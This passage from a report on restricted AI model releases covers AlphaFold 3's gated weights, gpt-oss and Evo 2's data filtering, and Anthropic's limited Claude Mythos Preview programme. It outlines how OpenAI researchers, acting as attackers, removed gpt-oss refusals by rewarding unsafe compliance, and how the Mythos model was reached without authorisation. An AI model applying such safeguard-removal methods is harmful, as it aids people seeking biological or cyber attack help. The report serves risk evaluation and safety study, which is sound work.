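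Meta still does not publish its strongest models. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that the more powerful Muse Wonder models remain available only through Meta's hosted services.

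## AlphaFold 3: a free server first, restricted weights later

Meta lost control of LLaMA because approved researchers had copies they could pass on. In May 2024, Google DeepMind avoided that risk with AlphaFold 3, a model for biologists, by letting outsiders use it only through a website. It built the model with Isomorphic Labs, a drug design company that also belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. Demis Hassabis runs both DeepMind and Isomorphic.

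AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional shape that a protein forms with other molecules, such as DNA, RNA or a drug. Drug developers value these predictions because most drugs work by attaching to a protein, and accurately predicting the fit helps chemists choose which compounds to make and test.

Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, tested the model on 428 known structures of a protein with a small molecule attached. They counted a prediction as correct if the small molecule's atoms were, on average, within about two ten-billionths of a metre of their true positions. Quanta Magazine reported that AlphaFold 3 got about 76% right, compared with 52% for the best alternative and 42% for an academic model called RoseTTAFold All-Atom. AlphaFold 3 also made errors that would matter to a chemist. It got the handedness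 of a molecule wrong in 4.4% of cases, like drawing a left glove for a right hand, and sometimes predicted ordered structures for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape.

### What outsiders got in May

The companies described AlphaFold 3 in the journal Nature on 8 May 2024 but published neither its weights nor its code. They instead supplied pseudocode, a human-readable outline of a program's steps that a computer cannot run.

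To make predictions, scientists had to use AlphaFold Server, a free website. It accepted proteins, DNA and RNA, but only a fixed list of other molecules, so users could not enter a newly designed drug. They could run ten predictions a day and could not use the results commercially. Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* said the server gave scientists "the majority" of AlphaFold 3's capabilities. The server lacked the ability most valuable to Isomorphic, which the article said was already using AlphaFold 3 to design drugs, both for itself and with pharmaceutical companies.

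Biologists had expected more because DeepMind had released the code of the previous version, AlphaFold 2. Other scientists had used it to build specialised websites, run predictions in bulk and study how the model worked. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University told the trade magazine GEN that studying how AlphaFold 3 worked would be impossible until DeepMind released the weights or someone reproduced the model. His group had rebuilt AlphaFold 2 as a program called OpenFold, and found that it could roughly predict one common protein shape after training only on another.

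The server's initial limit of ten predictions a day was enough for a biologist interested in one pair of proteins, but screening 10,000 pairs would have taken 1,000 days. DeepMind soon raised the limit to 20, and by July 2025 it was 30, according to *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*. Even at 30 a day, the same screening would have taken most of a year.

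### The letter to Nature

Ten scientists protested in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, 2024), which more than 1,050 others endorsed. They wrote that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. They also pointed out that the AlphaFold 3 paper's central claims included accurate predictions for drug-like molecules, which nobody could check because the server did not accept new ones. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but thought the companies had disclosed only enough for an announcement on a corporate website and that a scientific journal should ask for more.

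One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center, had reviewed the paper for Nature. He repeatedly asked for the code but never received it. He told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake, and they then published the revised paper without showing it to him.

Nature defended the exception in an unsigned editorial. Private companies pay for most of the world's research and much of it never reaches a journal, so the editors wanted to work with companies willing to submit theirs. AlQuraishi called this a double standard, since the journal expects academics to hand over their code. Anshul Kundaje of Stanford University called the paper an advertisement. Some readers sided with the company. One commenter on Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) found the complaint "ridiculous", because a dozen students with an account each could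 together run 7,000 predictions a month for free.

The editors had a reasonable case for publishing an incomplete description when the alternative might have been none, but that does not explain why Dunbrack could not see the code. Reviewers read unpublished work in confidence, so the companies would have given up far less by letting him test the program than by publishing it. His testing would also have given readers an independent check on the results.

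### Biosecurity or commerce

Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal considers many factors when authors withhold code, including "the potential implications for biosecurity". Her comment suggested a fear that someone could use AlphaFold 3 to design a toxin or a more dangerous virus.

DeepMind gave a commercial reason for withholding the code. According to a Nature news report quoted by Human Progress, it said that offering only a web server balanced access for research against "protecting commercial interests". An opinion article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology notes that DeepMind never gave biosecurity as a reason. John Jumper, a senior author of the AlphaFold 3 paper, said the developers had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed the small added biosecurity risk.

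The restrictions fit the commercial explanation better. DeepMind mainly asked whether users worked for profit, which is a poor guide to whether they are dangerous. Refusing to handle new small molecules might have hindered someone designing a poison, but DeepMind lifted that limit for non-commercial researchers six months later, when it gave them the full model. Developers more worried about misuse have chosen other limits. Evo 2's developers left some viruses out of the DNA model's training data, and OpenAI vets the users of its restricted biology model.

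### The terms of November 2024

After more than 500 people signed the letter, the developers promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. They released it on 11 November 2024. The protest probably influenced them, since the promise came within days of it, though they may already have been considering an academic release. An *Addendum* to the Nature paper recorded that the code was now public.

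Anyone could download the code, but it was only the part that runs a trained model, so it was of little use without the weights. For those, scientists had to apply. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form sets these terms:

- Only non-commercial organisations, or people acting on their behalf, may use the weights and the predictions. Google lists universities, non-profit organisations, research institutes, and educational, journalism and government bodies.
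- Users must not use either "in connection with any commercial activities", including research on behalf of a company.
- Users must not train a similar structure prediction model on AlphaFold 3's predictions.
- Users must get the weights directly from Google. They must not publish them, and may share them only within their own organisation and as the full terms allow.
- Users may publish, share and adapt predictions if they mark any changes and state that Google's terms still apply.

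Google decides on each application for the weights at its "sole discretion" and aims to reply within two or three working days. Every copy of the weights contains an identifier tied to one application, and Google keeps a record of the download even if the applicant deletes their account. Google could therefore trace a leaked copy to the person who requested it, unless that person had found and removed the identifier.

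The AlphaFold 3 code originally came with a licence that barred commercial use. Google DeepMind now offers it on GitHub under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use, but the weights remain restricted. A drug company can therefore use the code but has to train its own weights, and Google has not published the training code.

These terms also created work for universities. The University of Hong Kong tells each user to request a personal copy of the weights and to have a Gmail address as well as a university one. Monash University explains on its *AlphaFold 3* page that it does not supply the weights, so that users have to read the terms themselves. It recommends legal advice for any project with actual or potential commercial interests. That includes a lot of medical research, because university laboratories usually need a company to develop the promising compounds they find.

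### Copies built by others

Other developers began building their own versions before Google released its code in November. The pseudocode was detailed enough to work from, and the structures DeepMind had trained the model on were in a free public database. AlQuraishi's group started on a copy within weeks. By the time of the release, several companies, some of them in China, had built open-source tools based on AlphaFold 3, according to Best of AI's *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now open source* (2024).

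| Model | Developer | First release | Licence | Accuracy its developers reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a start-up | September 2024 | Non-commercial at first, later Apache 2.0 | 77% on the small-molecule test, against 76% for AlphaFold 3 |
| Protenix | ByteDance, the company behind TikTok | By November 2024 | Non-commercial at first, later Apache 2.0 | Broadly similar to AlphaFold 3 |
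| Boltz-1 | Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | November 2024 | MIT licence, which allows commercial use | About equal to AlphaFold 3 |
| OpenFold3, preview version | A consortium that includes AlQuraishi's group | October 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Equal on some tasks, behind on others |

Developers choose their own tests, so these reports deserve some caution. Buntz (2026), in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’*, writes that Chai-1, OpenFold3 and Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, roughly match or rival AlphaFold 3 at predicting how small molecules fit proteins. But he says the same of RoseTTAFold All-Atom, which is hard to reconcile with its 42% in DeepMind's tests. Nature's reporters were more careful in February 2026, writing that such models had "come close to fully matching" AlphaFold 3's performance, in a passage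 that Briefly reposted as *'An AlphaFold 4'*.

If Chai-1's figures are right, no other model matched AlphaFold 3 for about four months after publication. Drug companies waited about six months for Boltz-1, the first comparable model they could run and alter freely. University scientists waited six months and three days for Google to release AlphaFold 3's weights. Isomorphic's lead was longer than any of these periods because it had the model before Nature published the paper.

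Some copies of AlphaFold 3 are more useful to outsiders than the original. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that five drug companies are training OpenFold3 on their private data, which Google's terms would not let them do with AlphaFold 3. In September 2025, RosettaCommons' *AtomWorks & RosettaFold3 (in Foundry) now open-source on GitHub* announced the release of RF3, another open-source model, and the software used to prepare its training data. Boltz-1's funding also bears on the biosecurity argument, because MIT Jameel Clinic lists among the model's supporters a US Defense Threat Reduction Agency programme to find treatments against new biological and chemical threats. The agency was evidently willing to fund a model that anyone can download.

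### What the restriction protected

For the first few months, only Isomorphic and its partners could apply AlphaFold 3 to new compounds. The value of that head start is uncertain. Eli Lilly paid Isomorphic $45 million upfront in January 2024, before the paper appeared, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*. Novartis expanded its agreement in February 2025, when it could have used Boltz-1 for free, so it was presumably paying for more than access to AlphaFold 3. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who blogs about drug discovery, warned in 2024 that nobody can tell from a better structure whether a drug will be toxic or survive in the bloodstream. A company with six months' sole use of such predictions would still have nearly all the work of making a medicine left to do.

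The harm to researchers is just as hard to measure, because nobody has counted the projects they delayed or dropped. Several teams spent months and a great deal of computing power rebuilding a model that already existed. Academics studying why the model fails lost half a year, and those who want to work with industry still cannot use Google's weights. Researchers did gain several open models that they can retrain and use commercially, which they might not have had if DeepMind had published everything in May.

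Isomorphic Labs has shared much less of its next system. On 10 February 2026 it announced its Drug Design Engine, IsoDDE, in a 27-page technical report, but it has released no code, weights or public server. The company claims that IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test with unfamiliar proteins and small molecules, and that it scored about 76% on a test with antibodies, against AlphaFold 3's 48%. Isomorphic produced these figures itself, and The Pharma Letter notes that nobody has independently replicated them. AlphaFold Server is still running, but it offers fewer types of molecule than the full AlphaFold 3, according to EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute.

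Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* says that developers of open models have been "left guessing" how to achieve results similar to IsoDDE's. In 2024 they had AlphaFold 3's pseudocode to follow, and they caught up within months even though DeepMind was withholding the weights. A company that wants to keep a long lead may gain more by hiding its method than by hiding its weights, but it gives up the prestige of a paper in Nature. Isomorphic announced IsoDDE on its own website, which is where the letter had said an announcement like AlphaFold 3's belonged.

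Investors do not seem to mind that Isomorphic holds back its technology. The company raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and another $5 billion in November. In its November statement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) called IsoDDE "proprietary" and reported promising laboratory results, but it was still preparing its first drugs for trials in people.

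## gpt-oss and Evo 2: open weights with dangerous knowledge reduced

DeepMind chose which people could have AlphaFold 3 and what they could do with it. A developer can instead give a model to everyone and try to make sure it lacks a dangerous ability. Nobody has to apply, and leaks stop mattering because the weights are already public. But anyone with the weights can train the model further, so the developer also has to consider what others could turn it into. OpenAI and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation in California, both released models this way in 2025.

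### OpenAI's free models

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. The two models have 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, and anyone could download them under the Apache 2.0 licence and a usage policy. The larger model runs on a single specialised processor, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) argued that open models would help small organisations and emerging markets that could not afford or adapt hosted models. OpenAI also wanted people to build on models made in the United States.

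The gpt-oss models were not OpenAI's best. The larger one roughly matched o4-mini, one of the company's smaller hosted models, on the main reasoning tests, and handled only text. OpenAI recommended its API to customers who wanted images or built-in tools. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) noted that the company was still keeping its most valuable technology to itself. Meta adopted a similar arrangement in 2026, with open models alongside a closed flagship.

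OpenAI also tried to limit what gpt-oss could do. Before training, it removed text about hazardous subjects, especially biological ones, with a filter it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o. It also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Later it trained the models to refuse dangerous requests, though OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says a determined attacker could undo this training.

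### Building the attacker's version

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI pointed out that such figures describe only the version the developer released. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, the researchers acted as attackers and trained a nearly finished copy of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a procedure they called malicious fine-tuning.

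OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This limit is sensible because a group that could build an equivalent model would gain little from a free one.

The researchers first removed the model's refusals using reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for the answers its trainers want. They rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, and refusals fell almost to zero with no noticeable loss of general ability. For biology, they then trained it on specialist questions and on using a web browser to answer them. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI published only an outline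 of the method and did not release the altered models.

OpenAI wanted to know whether an altered model would reach the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without it. OpenAI's main comparison was o3, a stronger closed model that it had judged to be below High. The biology result was hard to predict because in July OpenAI had begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology as a precaution.

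OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to the dangerous abilities that people could already get from other open models. It treated this question as more important than in its earlier releases because it would have little control over the model once it released the weights.

### What the altered models could do

OpenAI compared the biology model with human experts on four main tests. Most of the tests used harmless questions that require skills an attacker would also need.

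| Test | What the model had to do | Expert level | Altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on things specialists learn from practice or from one another | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below |
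| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below |

The released model scored zero on the long written answers because it refused to give any. Much of the improvement in biology came from removing such refusals. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although the researchers had given it extra training on that task. It scored one point higher than o3 on the tacit knowledge test and lower on the other three.

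SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model. In a wider assessment, which included people trying to get harmful help, SecureBio found the altered model less reliable and less thorough than o3.

The cybersecurity training had little effect. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed three points below o3's. OpenAI also tested the models in five simulated computer networks, where they had to carry out a whole attack. Every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from misjudging time limits, misusing tools, or giving up on promising approaches too early, rather than from a lack of hacking skill. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively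 on long tasks, so a few hundred hacking puzzles could not add much.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this training. The researchers were more cautious about their results, because their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not redo the early stage of training, when a model learns most of its factual knowledge. A determined attacker might therefore do better than they did.

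### A moving comparison

The timing of competitors' releases made it easier for OpenAI to justify releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Partway through the work, two more Chinese open-weight models came out, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. They did well enough in biology for OpenAI to say that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what was already available.

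OpenAI compared a version of gpt-oss that it had trained to be dangerous with its competitors' ordinary models. This was a fairly strict test, because it probably exaggerated how much risk gpt-oss added. But as with GPT-2, a series of releases that each add a little risk can together reach a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves, and say that developers should consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

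### What the reviewers could check

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They read an early draft of the paper and details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. The reviewers did not train their own attacker's version of the model. OpenAI later explained that training one took so many resources that it preferred to have outsiders review its methods and results.

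The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR (2025) submitted 17 of the 22. OpenAI says it adopted nine of those, while METR counts eight.

Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test with only 108 questions. In OpenAI's earlier results, it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert level, so METR thought a model's score on it might be especially important in deciding whether OpenAI classed the model as High. An earlier version of the test had also made models look better than they were. OpenAI corrected the test, gave the altered model more practice at similar tasks, and added TroubleshootingBench, which uses procedures that scientists wrote down from their own laboratory work and that were not available online. OpenAI's o3 also fell short of the experts on TroubleshootingBench, so the case for classing it below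 High no longer depended on one test. Another recommendation was to leave ProtocolQA out of the decision because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying that nothing else it had gave the same information.

METR's most serious criticism was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI first replied that it makes a "holistic" judgement from test results, possible threats and available safeguards. When METR raised the issue again, OpenAI said that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or its reasoning. Outsiders can see that the altered gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but they have to trust OpenAI that o3 itself was below High.

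The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days. It did not ask METR whether to release the weights at all, or what would happen if, for instance, a well-funded biology start-up heavily retrained gpt-oss for its own purposes and then published the result. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to a confidential draft, and it says its conclusions did not change.

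Even with these limits, OpenAI gave outsiders more information at release than Meta did, since Meta released Muse Spark Open before publishing its full evaluation report. OpenAI published its method and results along with the weights. It also offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems in gpt-oss, though by then it could fix them only in later models.

### Whether the missing biology mattered

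OpenAI could check the effect of cutting the biology data by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini. The two are about equally good at general reasoning, but OpenAI had not made the same cut for o4-mini. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse in biology. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both models and found that they scored about the same.

Removing data could still be useful, since OpenAI had only halved several datasets, and a model trained on half as many textbooks may still learn most of the important facts. But the result means that OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss rested mainly on the model not being capable enough to be very dangerous, and much less on the knowledge left out of its training. That assurance gets weaker as models improve. The researchers expected that even small open models might reach the High capability threshold if progress continued at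 the same pace, and called for better ways to stop people from retraining them for harmful tasks.

### Evo 2: a gap in the training data

The Arc Institute excluded dangerous knowledge more cleanly from its model Evo 2, which works with DNA, whose four chemical letters carry the instructions for living things. Arc and its partners, including the chip company NVIDIA, trained Evo 2 to predict the next letter in a sequence, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Scientists use it to estimate whether a mutation is likely to cause disease and to design new sequences. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training data contained 9 trillion letters of DNA.

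Arc Institute first described Evo 2 in February 2025, and *Nature* published the paper in March 2026. Arc's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* announced that the team would share the weights, training data, and code for training and running the model. This puts Evo 2 at the fully open end of Solaiman's scale. By March 2026, people had downloaded its models more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face alone.

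Arc left out only the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. It kept the genomes of viruses that infect only bacteria. Doctors may one day use these viruses to treat infections that antibiotics can no longer cure. Arc's researchers used Evo 2 to design such viruses, and 16 of the 285 designs they tested worked against the intended bacteria without affecting unrelated strains.

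Arc Institute's *Evo 2* says that the omission made the model worse at predicting the DNA of human viruses and at related tasks. When testers tried to make it produce proteins from disease-causing viruses, the results were "effectively random". ScienceBlog reports that the model did no better than chance on certain tasks involving the excluded viruses. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that such omissions slow or deter misuse but do not reliably prevent it, and *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that evaluators should account for what a model could gain from more data. Arc says that stronger models will need further safety work.

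Because Arc published the data, other scientists can check that it excludes what Arc says it does. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for gpt-oss. But Arc cannot make exceptions. A vaccine researcher studying a human virus gets the same weakened model as everyone else, whereas a company that hosts its model could give that researcher a fuller version.

### Measuring what a filter can do

Neither release isolates the effect of filtering, because neither developer published an otherwise identical model trained with the removed data included. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for language models in *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the AI Security Institute. They complained that companies often mention filtering their training data without saying precisely what they removed or how they checked the effect.

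The researchers trained several models from scratch, some on filtered text and others on unfiltered text. All had the same design, 6.9 billion parameters and the same amount of training text. The filter had up to two stages. First, a program checked each document against a list of specialist words and passed any that contained fewer than two of them, which cleared over 90% of the documents. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then selected which of the rest to remove. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list had caught, about 8% of the main collection.

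To avoid handling dangerous information, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test of related but fairly harmless knowledge. The test was flawed because always picking the longest answer would score 46%, while guessing blindly among the four options should score 25%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer without reading them, and made a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On general subjects, they performed about as well as the unfiltered model.

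More importantly, filtering withstood further training better than earlier protections, which developers add after a model has learned the dangerous material. With those protections, a few hundred steps of further training, each a small adjustment of the weights, were usually enough to restore the knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant biological text, and still had much less of the knowledge than the unfiltered model. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the best earlier methods.

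The researchers say that 10,000 steps is not a lot. Someone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training data would be harder to get, since the fairly harmless dataset used in their tests cost its makers over $200,000. But they do not know how much effort it would take to assemble a dangerous dataset, or how well it would work.

### What a model can read for itself

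A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary. This is a serious limit now that many AI systems search the web. The researchers point out that a person who can find the information could also read it without the model, but a model might still explain or combine what it finds.

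Circuit breaking, a form of additional training that disrupts how a model processes chosen subjects, reduced the problem. Models with this protection did poorly on the questions even when the text they were given contained the answer. But none of the defences worked when the researchers combined further training with supplied text. The researchers also tried training the filtered models on invented documents that taught false biology, but this often raised the models' scores, perhaps because it made them familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

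The experiment is weaker evidence about the largest models, because it used small, text-only models that were less capable than other open models of their size. It also tested only factual knowledge, which is just part of what an attacker would need. O'Brien and colleagues may have seen a large benefit from removing data, while OpenAI saw none, because they removed nearly everything their filter associated with the subject, whereas OpenAI left half of several datasets in place. The models and tests also differed so much that this explanation remains a guess.

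The open-book result could be useful to companies that host their models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without certain knowledge, then connect it to a restricted library for trusted users who need that knowledge. The provider would not have to rely only on refusals to keep the knowledge from everyone else, and approved scientists would still get the help that Evo 2's users lack.

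Filtering seems to work better against some dangers than others. Other researchers who removed toxic writing from training data found that their models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific facts, which appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. They did not test hacking, which probably falls in between. Hacking draws on the same understanding of software as writing and repairing programs, so filtering out enough text to prevent it would probably make a model much worse at programming.

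## Claude Mythos Preview: a model for chosen defenders only

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the model's ability to break into software to its general strength in coding and reasoning. A company that sells help with programming can hardly remove the knowledge behind hacking from its model, so it has to limit the danger in some other way. Anthropic left the ability in place but kept the weights to itself and gave hosted access only to organisations that look after important software, under a scheme called Project Glasswing.

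### Thousands of unknown flaws

In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search for zero-days and found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance.

Anthropic described three cases in which the software's maintainers had already fixed the flaws. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, for 16 years. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers, the model combined several flaws into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

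The exploits are a better argument for withholding the model than the old flaws that made the headlines. An attacker needs a working way to use a flaw, not just its location, which is mainly what defenders need. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to run their own code on someone else's machine, left it working overnight, and had a complete exploit in the morning. If the model were public, many people could attempt attacks that previously required an expert.

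Most of the flaws were still unrepaired, so describing them would have helped attackers. For many of them, Anthropic instead published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document describing the flaw. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text is the same. This can prove that Anthropic had written up the flaw by April, but until the document is released, outsiders cannot judge from the hash how serious the flaw is.

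### The case for a head start

Anthropic expected other companies to catch up soon. In June it estimated that many would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. If defenders repair a flaw before then, an attacker who finds it later can do little with it. Anthropic therefore wanted the people responsible for the most widely used software to search it for flaws first. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) later called this lead time "a window of time".

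The company also lacked the means to release the model safely. It said in May that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude model and eventually offer models as capable as Mythos Preview to everyone.

This reasoning depends on developers repairing the flaws, and their customers installing the patches, before attackers get an equally good model. It also depends on defenders finding most of the flaws that attackers would later find. The head start doesn't help protect software whose makers are outside the project, unless someone else searches that software for flaws.

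### Two hundred members

Anthropic announced the project with 11 other organisations and counted itself as the twelfth launch partner. Nine of the 11 were technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, and the network and security suppliers Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software got access and could scan open-source programs as well as their own.

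Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. At those prices, reading 10 million tokens of code once would cost $250, though a thorough search may go over the same code many times. Anthropic also gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source security, and promised a public report within 90 days.

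On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. The main criterion, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), was that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that for most of the new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

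Starting with suppliers such as Microsoft and the Linux Foundation makes sense because a fix to their software can protect every customer who installs it. But the first group had few members from power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware, as Anthropic acknowledged when it added some in June. Organisations in these sectors run specialised systems that the big technology companies do not maintain, and they lost about two months of the head start.

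Anthropic did not name the new members. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports, citing its sources, that the security companies Netskope and Rubrik were among them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also had access. Justin Beals, who runs the security start-up Strike Graph, told SiliconANGLE that "opacity is not a security strategy". He supported a controlled release but wanted continuing checks on the members, since hackers would now have more reason to target them. Publishing the list could make the members easier to target, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic applied its criterion fairly unless they know which organizations it accepted and which it turned down.

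Most defenders were still outside Glasswing. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, at least a thousand times the number of members Glasswing had in June. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme. Other security teams could ask for fewer restrictions on Anthropic's weaker models, but not for Mythos Preview. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger scheme with three tiers of access and moved existing members into the least restricted tier.

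### Unauthorised users on launch day

A small group began using Mythos Preview without Anthropic's permission on the first day, 7 April, Bloomberg reported two weeks later. The group collects information about unreleased AI models in a private online chat, and a person working for one of Anthropic's contractors seems to have helped it. According to The Next Web, the group used its knowledge of Anthropic's usual practices to work out where to find the model, and showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

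The group reportedly acted out of curiosity and did not attack anyone. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through an outside supplier's systems and had no evidence that the problem had spread beyond those systems or affected its own core systems.

Because Anthropic hosted the model, it could still cut off the group's access, which Meta could not do after the LLaMA leak. But the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story, so for two weeks Anthropic either did not notice the intrusion or did not stop it. Monitoring users and closing accounts only helps if the host spots the wrong users in time. Those users also keep any exploits the model wrote before their accounts were closed.

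The number of legitimate users made a lapse more likely. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, as saying "it was bound to happen". He thought thousands of people at the member organisations probably had access. Each of them could misuse an account or lose control of it, much as each researcher approved for LLaMA could leak the weights. Contractors add risk because they protect their own systems and Anthropic does not manage them directly.

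Lindner went further and said that if a random chat group could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence, but a government has far more resources than a chat group and, unlike the group, would have no reason to show a journalist what it had done. Anthropic's lead time may therefore have been shorter than the public record suggests.

### What the members found

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, halfway to its 90-day deadline. Its *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) says the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities (rated high or critical). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser.

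The company had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them serious. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those rated serious. They confirmed that 90.6% were real but agreed that only 62.4% were serious, so the model was much better at identifying flaws than at judging their severity.

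By October the totals were far larger. Partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, CNA reported, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found 5,500 more between April and October. Over 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical.

These figures come from Anthropic and its partners, and outsiders cannot check most of them because they concern private code. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), the partner data came from just 33 reports. The organisations rated their findings differently, so one company's "high" may be another's "medium".

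Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times greater. The project had about 200 members by June, roughly six times the number that reported, so the estimate is plausible if the rest found about as much on average. That is a big assumption, because organisations with impressive results may have been more willing to report, and a few very large companies could account for much of the 129,000.

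### How much they fixed

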